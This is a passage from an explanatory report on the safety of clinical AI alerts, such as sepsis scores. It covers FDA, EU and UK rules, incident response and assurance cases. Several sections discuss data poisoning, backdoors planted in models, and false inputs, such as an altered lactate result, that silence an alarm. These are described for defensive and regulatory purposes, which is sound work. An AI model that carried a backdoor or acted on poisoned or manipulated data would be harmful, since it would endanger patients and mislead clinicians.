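Hospitals often name human review as the safeguard in the meantime. Schabacker objected that an organisation cannot tell from a brief glance at an X-ray how often reviewers catch serious errors. The objection is sound because, in the mammogram study described earlier, some radiologists spotted more than twice as many altered images as others. A policy that only requires a clinician to look therefore gives very little assurance that altered images will be caught.

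A hospital can measure how often reviewers catch the model's errors by placing known errors in a practice worklist, away from live care. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the true rate could be between about 70% and 97%, so the exercise has to continue. Reviewers may also be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a shift. The hospital can avoid that problem by checking how many of the model's confirmed errors staff had corrected at the time, though this only covers errors that somebody eventually found.

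Suspending a model has drawbacks that depend on what staff use instead. Switching off an alarm filter brings back the false alarms it removed. A radiology department would go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and urgent cases would wait longer, as they did in the Hamburg simulation. For sepsis, nurses could return to fixed limits and scheduled observations. If those would find fewer cases than a model with 60% sensitivity, keeping the model running with extra checks may be safer than turning it off. Suspending too readily would also help an attacker who only wanted to disable the alarm. Staff should practise working without the model, because a ward that has relied on a score for years may have lost its earlier routine.

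### Investigating and restoring

The investigating team first preserves evidence by copying the model, its settings, the inputs and the logs before anyone installs a fix. It also stops retraining so that suspect records don't enter the next version. The team then identifies every patient the system scored during the affected period. Clinicians need to recheck those still in hospital immediately, because a patient whose sepsis the model missed yesterday may still be treatable.

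If poisoned training data caused the problem, the hospital can return to the last version of the model trained before those data arrived. If the fault is in a sensor or connection, an older model would receive the same false readings, and retesting the model on stored cases would miss the problem.

Before restoring alerts, the hospital can run the repaired system silently and compare its inputs with the original readings. A few days of matching data may be enough when investigators have found and fixed a specific fault. If they never found the cause, the hospital can justify restoring alerts only by showing that the system performs well again. It needs about 33 confirmed cases, or a little over three more weeks, to show that sensitivity is back at 80% rather than 60%.

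## What regulators require and what remains voluntary

Much of the testing and monitoring described so far is optional. In the United States, a company's duties depend first on whether its software counts as a medical device. If it does, the company usually has to show the FDA evidence before selling it, and must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions afterwards. The FDA's device rules don't apply to other software, even if nurses rely on it every hour.

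### Which systems count as devices

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
- It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
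- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Most clinical alarms fail at least one condition. These examples come from the guidance:

| Software | Main reasons it remains a device |
|---|---|
| Sepsis or stroke alert based on a patient's record | Specific diagnosis, urgent decision |
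| Deterioration alert based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Analyses a pattern, urgent decision |
| Detection of an irregular rhythm from an ECG | Analyses a pattern, specific diagnosis |
| Software that tells two kinds of stroke apart on a scan | Analyses an image, specific diagnosis |
| Low-glucose warning based on sensor readings every 30 minutes | Analyses a pattern, urgent decision |
| Detection of a heart attack from wearable sensors | Analyses signals, urgent decision |

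The FDA considers urgency because it doubts that a clinician making a critical decision has time to check the software's reasoning. It adds in its guidance that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

The boundary is less clear for slower predictions. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. One example is a score for future heart problems based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score for the next 24 hours would remain under FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who advise device companies, point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance gives no cutoff between 24 hours and the longer period.

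The FDA has not reviewed every product that in principle counts as a medical device. When it authorised its first AI tool for predicting sepsis in 2024, MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using others that the agency had not reviewed.

### Wearables sold for wellness

In January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on general wellness products, which are low-risk and meant for purposes such as fitness and sleep. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a wristband may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without FDA review if it doesn't pierce the skin and its maker sells it only for wellness. The maker must not claim that it diagnoses disease or guides treatment. The wristband may display a suggestion to see a professional about a reading, but may not label the reading abnormal.

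This reverses the position the FDA took in a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimated blood pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger expect many more products to reach the market without review as a result.

The change matters most when someone uses a wellness product's readings for a purpose the maker disclaims. An insurer might examine months of heart-rate data from a wristband whose maker never had to show the FDA how it protects those data. But an app that claims to detect a heart attack is still a medical device, as is a glucose sensor with a filament under the skin.

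### The binding cybersecurity law

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding cybersecurity law for medical devices in the United States. It has applied to new applications since March 29, 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers have to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how they will disclose them
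- design and maintain the device to give reasonable assurance that it is secure, and supply patches, as soon as possible for critical flaws
- provide a software bill of materials

These duties address many of the ways an intruder could falsify a reading, such as by exploiting the flaws in the Contec monitors. However, the law does not mention machine learning, and it does not specifically require a sepsis score to withstand a false lactate result or a developer to check its training labels. The FDA can interpret "reasonable assurance" to include protection against such attacks, and has started to do so in draft guidance.

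Section 524B also leaves out much of the equipment already in hospitals. It generally applies to a device cleared before March 2023 only if the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new application. The manufacturer must supply patches, but the law doesn't require hospitals to install them.

### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's most specific advice on attacks against models is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued on January 7, 2025. It lists seven risks that an attacker could create or make worse.

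| Risk | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add false or altered data |
| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged data to infer details of the model or copy it |
| Evasion | Alter inputs so that the model misclassifies them |
| Data leakage | Exploit a flaw to reach sensitive training or patient data |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its data too closely, so that it copes badly with changed inputs |
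| Model bias | Manipulate training data, plant a backdoor or exploit a bias in a ready-made model |
| Performance drift | Shift the input data gradually |

Some of these overlap. The draft lists backdoors under bias, although poisoning is the usual way to plant them. Overfitting and drift are usually accidental, but including them is sensible because the data rarely show whether a fault was deliberate.

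The draft asks manufacturers to do at least two kinds of test. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed data, such as text where a number belongs, to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, authorised testers try to break in. Both can find crashes and insecure connections, but neither necessarily tests the model. A false lactate result of 1.1 mmol/L is well formed, and a model with a backdoor can run on a secure server. A manufacturer could therefore pass both tests without knowing how easily a plausible false reading would silence its alarm. However, the draft also asks manufacturers to explain why their tests suit the model's risks, which gives a reviewer grounds to ask for more testing.

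The controls the FDA suggests are uneven. For poisoning, it proposes authenticating and cleaning the data, screening for anomalies and checking cryptographic hashes. For evasion, it proposes adversarial training and strict input checks, and asks companies to report any loss of accuracy. These measures are reasonable, though tests of such defences have found limits.

Other suggestions are poorly suited to the attacks they are meant to stop. Watermarking a model helps prove who owns it but does not protect against forged data. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations train a model without revealing their records to one another, so no one can inspect all the data, as in federated learning. Differential privacy is more useful because it limits how much any single record can influence the model, but it can reduce accuracy.

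### Monitoring under the draft

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The draft says the FDA does not generally require a performance monitoring plan for these devices. The main exception is when a plan is a special control, a requirement that the FDA attaches to a whole type of device. The agency can set such a control when it creates a new device type, and it can also make a plan a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. Other manufacturers may include a plan voluntarily.

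According to the draft, a good plan includes checks for corrupted or shifting input data, changes in patients and changes in how staff use the device. These checks would detect some manipulation as well as ordinary faults. The draft also states that testing before sale may not completely control the risks, because a device's operating conditions can change. This is a strong argument for monitoring and is hard to reconcile with leaving most plans optional.

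All of this is still only advice, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and companies may take another approach that meets the law. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the draft received 48 submissions and that some commenters questioned whether it should cover all AI or only the more advanced kinds.

MedTech Dive reported that the final version was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that it had moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. It appears not to have been published by early December 2026, and it may not be published in fiscal 2027 either, since the FDA has dropped four documents from a previous year's top list.

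### What reviewers already ask

FDA reviewers are already asking about the cybersecurity of AI devices, before the guidance is final. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in these questions, including questions about data poisoning. Reviewers have also asked about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The law firm sells advice on these applications and gives no numbers, so its account shows that reviewers ask such questions but not how often.

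Hogan Lovells connects the increase to the draft and to AAMI CR515:2025, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which writes standards for medical devices. The report describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning. Two of them are missing from the FDA's seven. One is tampering with the model's output, such as changing an alert on its way to a nurse's phone without altering the data or the model. The other is an attack through a compromised software library or other outside component.

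The FDA has recognised CR515, so companies can use it to support an application but don't have to. But a company can't easily ignore a question about poisoning while the FDA is deciding whether to clear its product. Voluntary advice can therefore affect devices before it is final. The questions and answers normally stay confidential, so a hospital can't find out whether reviewers raised poisoning with the maker of a particular alarm.

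### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer may need a new clearance each time it retrains a model. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports that the FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices on August 18, 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a version of the guidance for medical devices in general among its priorities.

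The plans can also become part of binding rules. In June 2026 the FDA published an order covering machine learning software that measures features of medical images and comes with a change plan (FDA, 2026). The order puts this software in class II, the middle of three device classes (separate from the recall classes), and attaches special controls.

A company that discovers poisoned records could retrain on clean data and release the repaired model without waiting for another review, if its change plan covers that update. But the same plan could let a model retrained on corrupted data reach hospitals just as quickly. An accuracy test could miss a backdoor, so the plan also needs to include a way to check where new records came from.

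### What the Bayesian Health clearance shows

The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device is a good example of how much evidence the public can see. The software analyses 115 kinds of information from a patient's record and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". The FDA (2026) cleared it on April 30, 2026 and published the company's ten-page summary with the clearance letter.

Bayesian Health tested the device on 7,732 stays at four hospitals. A computer first ruled out stays with no sign of infection and organ failure. Doctors reviewed the rest and found sepsis in 233.

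| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis stays flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
| Stays without sepsis that received no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Individual flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

The company had decided beforehand that the lower end of the interval should exceed 80% for each of the first two measures. The device missed that target for sepsis stays. The summary acknowledges this and explains that the case for equivalence rested on all the results together, including the accuracy of individual flags.

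Staff would see about nine flags for every correct one. The proportion of correct flags is higher when counted by stay. The device flagged 185 sepsis stays in time and 784 stays without sepsis, so about 19% of those stays were flagged correctly.

The comparison device, Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, gives one score, on request, for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's summary for that device, reports that 151 of the 698 patients in one main analysis had sepsis. That is about 22%, compared with 3% in the Bayesian Health study. If 22% of Bayesian Health's patients had had sepsis, and the device had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 68% of flagged stays would have been correct. Its low share of correct flags is therefore largely due to monitoring every patient. This difference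 in patients also makes it hard to tell from the public figures which device is more accurate.

A more serious omission is that the summary gives no separate result for flags that came before onset or before treatment. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of onset, whether before or after, and the inputs also include orders for drugs and consultations. The first version of Epic's model failed on these early flags. Bayesian Health's device may do much better, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it does.

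### Security evidence the public cannot see

The summary devotes only two sentences to cybersecurity.

| Subject | What the public record contains | What it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| False or missing inputs | The company simulated measurement errors and gaps | Results, or any test of deliberate changes |
| Cybersecurity | The company did a risk analysis and tests based on FDA guidance | The attacks considered, the results, any mention of poisoning |
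| Monitoring | A plan to track flags and stays, investigate declines and inform users | How often the company checks, what decline triggers action, any findings |
| Updates | No authorised change plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database | When the company expects to change the model |

The older device's record is fuller because the FDA publishes a longer summary when it creates a new type of device. Prenosis varied each patient's measurements at random 1,000 times, within limits such as 15% for lactate and 10% for creatinine, and the scores barely changed. Innolitics also reproduces a test in which Prenosis shifted one measurement at a time by half its permitted error, and the scores stayed close to the originals.

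These tests are sensible checks for ordinary laboratory error, but they provide little evidence about manipulation. Random errors in 22 measurements partly cancel out, whereas an attacker would choose changes that all push the score the same way. An attacker could also make larger changes. In the simulation, a lactate result of 4.0 mmol/L could vary between 3.4 and 4.6, but an attacker could replace it with 1.0. Innolitics's digest of the record lists "adversarial example mitigation" among the device's security features but describes no method or result.

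ImmunoScore has one useful protection against lost data. Twelve of its 22 inputs are required, and it returns "No Result" if any of them is still missing after three and a half hours. An attack that blocked those laboratory results would therefore leave the patient without a score, which is safer than a score calculated from guessed values.

When it authorised ImmunoScore in 2024, the FDA placed software for predicting or diagnosing sepsis in class II with special controls, now in section 880.6316 of its regulations. Unlike guidance, these controls bind every later device of the type. Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024) reported that the authorisation set specific post-sale requirements, so Bayesian Health's monitoring plan is probably compulsory. Its summary states that testing followed the relevant special controls but doesn't address them individually,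 so a reader can't match each requirement to the evidence.

Bayesian Health gave the FDA more documentation than it published, so the short public record does not show that the company neglected security. Publishing a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the company could still publish what it assumed an attacker could do and how the device performed under attack, without explaining how to repeat the attack. As written, the FDA's 2025 draft recommends six kinds of information for public summaries, including the type of model, the data and plans for updates, but cybersecurity tests are not among them.

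### European and British rules

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must also reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. A medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software.

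This is more specific than section 524B, but "where appropriate" leaves a lot to technical standards and assessors' judgement. It doesn't specify how strong an attack a sepsis score or an ECG model has to withstand.

Article 15 also does not apply to medical devices yet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it would apply to them from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Until Article 15 applies, manufacturers must follow EU device law, which requires information security but doesn't name attacks on machine learning.

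Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 15. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software, and since June 2025 they have required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively after sale, but they contain no specific rules on poisoning or evasion. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026.

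### The case for lighter rules and the case against

Delay can harm patients too. The FDA received Bayesian Health's application on March 6, 2025 and cleared its alarm almost 14 months later. If the alarm saves lives, patients lost some of that benefit in the meantime, although the dates don't show how much of that time the company spent answering questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and other businesses, but it accepts that rules can be too lax as well as too strict.

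The lack of confirmed attacks on clinical models is also a reason for restraint. Compulsory attack tests would cost every developer money to prevent something that may be rare, and today's tests could soon be out of date. Small companies and hospitals that build their own models would struggle most with the cost. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

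The case against lighter rules is that buyers can't judge security for themselves. A model with a backdoor performs normally in demonstrations and accuracy tests, so a company that spends money on security has trouble proving that its product is better than a competitor's. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software. But they question whether the January 2026 changes put innovation ahead of patient safety, and note that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment.

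Lighter rules make most sense for wellness products and slow risk scores, where someone usually has time to check a wrong result. They are much harder to defend for an alarm that a nurse has to act on within minutes. Even for these alarms, the objections to compulsory attack tests apply less to disclosure, because publishing a short account of security tests a company has already done would cost little and need not delay clearance.

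Monitoring costs more, but there are also strong reasons for it. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said models may become less accurate over time, MedTech Dive reports. Requiring monitoring plans for all urgent alarms would extend what the FDA already appears to do for sepsis software.

The FDA may next write rules for generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for views on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, an approach the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* stresses that the paper proposes no change in policy. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagree widely about what it should do.

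## Building an assurance case

The public summary for Bayesian Health's sepsis alarm reports accuracy, simulated measurement errors and security testing separately, so readers have to work out whether the results together show that the alarm is safe to use. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, sets out that reasoning. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices already require such cases.

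### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "the model flags at least 80% of sepsis patients on the adult wards". The evidence might be a test on 400 patients with sepsis. To connect the evidence to the claim, the case needs an argument that those 400 patients resemble the ones on the wards. The claim also depends on assumptions, for instance that the laboratory will keep measuring lactate the same way. If the laboratory changes its method, the test results are still true but no longer support the claim.

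An assurance case splits a large claim into smaller ones until each can be checked directly. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a standard way to do this for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces one part of the argument. The last column of the table applies the stages to an imaginary sepsis alert.

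| Stage | What developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which part of keeping patients safe depends on the model | Nurses also check patients every four hours, so the model is not the only protection |
| Requirements | That measurable targets capture those safety needs | 80% sensitivity, with little loss when one result is missing |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Patients from every ward, with labels that doctors have reviewed |
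| Learning | That the type of model and the training suit the targets | Reasons for choosing this model and cutoff |
| Verification | That the model meets the targets on data its developers have not seen | A separate team tests it on another hospital's records |
| Deployment | That the targets still hold in the working system | A silent trial, then continued checks on the assumptions |

Developers often have to repeat stages. For example, they may need to collect more data if verification shows that the model fails for one group of patients. Hawkins and colleagues describe a kidney injury model whose high accuracy was weak evidence that it performed well for women, because 93.6% of its training data came from men.

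AMLAS covers security only where it affects safety, so the case would include a false lactate result that silences an alert but not a leak of patients' names. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record the false inputs they expect, including those from adversaries, and to design the wider system to stay acceptably safe when those inputs occur. Developers still have to choose a threat model, and the case will be easier to write if they assume a weak attacker.

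### A trial of the method on sepsis treatment

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. They then used 984,269 data points from the MIMIC-III database to count how often doctors' recorded decisions and the model's recommendations each matched one of these hazards.

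The doctors' decisions were hazardous 21,489 times and the model's 20,079 times. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for hazardous decisions, which reduced its count to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors'.

The exercise turned a general worry about bad advice into something the team could count and reduce. But the definitions are debatable. Doctors gave little or no treatment in 54% of the cases of very low blood pressure, and they are unlikely to have been wrong every time. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and acknowledge that low blood pressure has no clear threshold. They call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

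All four hazards depend on the recorded blood pressure, and none involves an attacker. If someone replaced a dangerously low reading with a normal one, the model could therefore recommend no treatment without triggering the check for untreated low pressure.

### Risk scores and deliberate acts

Makers of medical devices normally manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm from each would be, reduce the risks that are too high and keep collecting information after sale. They can use this work as evidence in an assurance case, but they also have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

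AAMI 34971, *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to artificial intelligence* (2022), is a companion guide for machine learning that adds no new process or requirements to ISO 14971. AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a joint version in 2023, and AAMI reports that the FDA had recognised the 2022 text. ISO's own machine learning guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, includes information security among the risks. According to BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, the ISO guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. A sepsis alert that passes uncertain cases to a language model, as a later version of COMPOSER does, would therefore need other guidance for that part.

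Many teams turn the two estimates into a score:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Estimating risk from past failure rates and the severity of harm works well for faults such as a loose electrode. If 2,000 monitors had 100 such faults last year, the manufacturer can expect roughly 100 next year. Attacks have no comparable rate, because an attacker chooses the time and the patient and changes method when one fails. A newly discovered flaw can also suddenly make an attack more likely on every device of the same type. If a team uses the past rate of confirmed attacks on clinical models, which is zero, the calculated risk is zero however severe the harm would be.

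ISO 14971 allows for unknown probabilities. A manufacturer that cannot estimate one lists the possible consequences and bases its decisions on those. A team can also split the probability into parts:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(nobody notices in time, given success)

Tests can provide evidence about the second and third parts for a specified type of attacker, but not about the first. The team can still rank attempts by the access and effort they need. Ignoring likelihood would give a months-long operation by a foreign state the same priority as a tired employee typing in a false value.

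Another problem is that risk scores often treat each device separately. In a 2024 review of several scoring methods, Elnawawy and colleagues argued that failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail, does not show how a flaw in a glucose meter could spread to the predictions of a model elsewhere. They also found that the developers of software for detecting diabetic eye disease had assessed their own program but not the camera that supplied its images and came with a computer running Windows 7.

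### Tracing a false reading to the patient

Mitra and colleagues (2025) trace a false input through the whole system. Their systems-theoretic method treats an accident as a failure of control among connected devices and people, which can happen even when no part has broken. The analyst first diagrams what each device or person controls and what information each receives, then chooses a harm and looks for ways the system could cause it.

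The main example is an app that recommends insulin doses. Mitra and colleagues started from dangerously low blood glucose and traced it back to an insulin overdose, then to a wrong prediction of high glucose, and finally to a flaw in the connection between the glucose meter and the model that could let in false readings. Someone who assessed only the app would miss the flaw, while a network specialist might find it without realising that it could lead to an overdose.

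The team also built analysis software that collects published attacks, known flaws and reports of device problems, and uses a language model to draft possible routes to harm. The team drew control diagrams for two authorised devices, the insulin app and a program that measures bone density. A tool that searches for published attacks on similar models found relevant attacks for four of the five devices tested. The paper gives a complete route from flaw to harm only for the insulin app.

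Mitra and colleagues also examined the summaries that manufacturers submitted to the FDA. For over 65% of devices with machine learning, the summary either gave no information about how the manufacturer assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. Some manufacturers may have done more than they published. The researchers also found over 1,460 reports of problems with such devices from 2015 to 2024. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs or missed findings, so tracing bad data through a system would be useful even if nobody ever attacked it.

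This was a desk analysis of public documents, and nobody attacked a working device. The software drafts attack routes whether or not the device has safeguards that would block them, so people have to remove the routes that don't apply. The study also didn't compare the results with those of analysts working without the software.

### A hypothetical sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that altered inputs will not cause a dangerous missed alert unnoticed. It first has to define the terms:

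- "Altered inputs" means changes by someone who has one ordinary staff login or controls one bedside monitor, but not both.
- A missed alert is "dangerous" if a patient with sepsis, whom the correct data would have flagged, goes two hours without an alert.
- It is "unnoticed" if no clinician assesses the patient during those two hours.

These definitions exclude an intruder who controls the laboratory system. They also exclude patients the model misses when the data are correct, so the hospital needs a separate claim about those patients.

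The hospital can then divide the main claim into four.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** altered values do not reach the model without a warning | Testers change values at each handover in a copy of the system | Readings that were already false when the device recorded them |
| **Model:** one false source does not cancel the alert for a patient who is clearly getting worse | Testers replace each source in stored sepsis cases with plausible normal values | Patients whose illness shows in only one or two results |
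| **Staff:** a clinician assesses a deteriorating patient within two hours, even without an alert | Audits of day and night rounds, and exercises in which an expected alert does not appear | Staff who take the lack of an alert as reassurance |
| **Recovery:** the hospital finds the alteration and rechecks affected patients while treatment can still help | Timed drills using the hospital's own logs | Nobody may have a reason to start looking |

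The data claim is too broad. Comparing the record with the laboratory's copy would reveal an altered result, but not a blood sample from the wrong patient. The hospital has to either add an identity check when staff take blood or exclude swapped samples from the claim.

The model claim is probably false for some patients. If lactate is a patient's only abnormal result, a false normal value removes the only sign of illness available to the model. A fallback alarm for extreme readings would not help, because it would receive the same false value. The case should state how many of the stored sepsis patients have only one abnormal result.

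*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a supplement to AMLAS from NHS Digital, is useful for the other two claims. It recommends setting safety requirements for human factors such as automation bias, and involving clinicians throughout. It also advises the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who will monitor the model, because a gradual decline is hard to spot and the manufacturer will not always be on site. If each expects the other to keep the logs, there will be no evidence for the recovery claim.

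The first three claims describe successive barriers, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Suppose the data checks miss 20% of alterations, half of those cancel an alert, and staff overlook 30% of the resulting cases. If the failures were independent, the share of alterations that led to an unnoticed missed alert would be

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%

But the nurse sees the same false lactate result as the model. If staff therefore overlook 80% of these cases, the figure rises to 8%. These numbers are invented, but a real assurance case could contain the same mistake. The hospital should measure how staff respond when they also see the false data.

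AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, so much of this case falls outside it. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to combine the method with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

### What 300 successful tests show

Suppose testers alter the data of 300 sepsis patients and the alert still sounds every time. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be

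(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If all 300 tests pass, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in the 300 would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

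The calculation requires independent tests. Ten alterations for each of 30 patients would not count as 300 independent tests, because a model that handles one alteration to a patient's record correctly is likely to handle similar ones correctly too.

The result also applies only to cases like those tested. If the testers changed one value at a time, it gives no upper bound on the failure rate when someone controls a monitor and changes four values together. The tests can also miss rare failures. If 0.5% of the alterations testers might have tried would cancel the alert, the system would still pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time.

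More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. Paterson and colleagues recommend gathering verification data with an "adversarial mindset" and including more of the realistic cases likely to cause trouble. Testing on this data no longer estimates an everyday failure rate, but it is more likely to find failures. In their example of a system that reads road signs, the team adds more and more fog until performance falls below the target, then compares that amount of fog with what the car is likely to meet.

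A sepsis team could measure how large an error in a lactate result has to be to suppress the alert. If 0.5 mmol/L is enough, ordinary laboratory error might cause a missed alert. If it takes 3 mmol/L, the data checks have to catch errors of at least that size.

### When the case becomes paperwork

Critics object that the people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go into use, and that they start with the claim that it is safe and look for evidence to support it. The finished case may then only confirm what they already believed. The amount of paperwork can make this worse, because a reviewer can confirm that every piece of evidence exists without asking whether it supports the claim. The AMLAS process, for example, produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking system.

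Ready-made argument patterns carry a similar risk. They save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Teams have applied AMLAS to car braking, wildfire detection and sepsis treatment in published examples, but these do not show that it made patients or drivers safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method.

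Independent challenge is the most important reply to this objection. Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be sufficiently independent of development, with more independence for more critical models. That helps keep the tests unbiased, but someone also needs to look for flaws in the argument itself. For the sepsis alert, an outside reviewer might ask why the threat model excludes the laboratory system. The hospital should let the reviewer choose some of the tests and should publish any unresolved disagreements alongside the case.

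Authors can also record their doubts next to the claims they affect, and reviewers should be suspicious of a case that records none. Festor and colleagues' table of hazards, for example, has a column for caveats and uncertainties. In the sepsis case, an entry might be "no exercise has tested the staff claim at night". A named person would then have to run the exercise or explain why the alert is safe enough without it.

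Finally, the hospital can decide in advance what would make it withdraw the case. These conditions might include an unexplained mismatch between the laboratory's results and the record, a software update that nobody has retested, or a night exercise in which staff miss too many patients. Without such conditions, people can explain away almost any bad result. For example, when Bayesian Health's alarm missed its sensitivity target, readers of the public summary couldn't tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

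Once the case is withdrawn, the hospital can no longer rely on the old argument and has to justify continued use of the alert. It need not switch the alert off at once, since the alternative may be worse for patients. Paterson and colleagues describe a hazard found during deployment of a prostate cancer system. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had not foreseen this during design, and the discovery led it to reassess its original hazard analysis.
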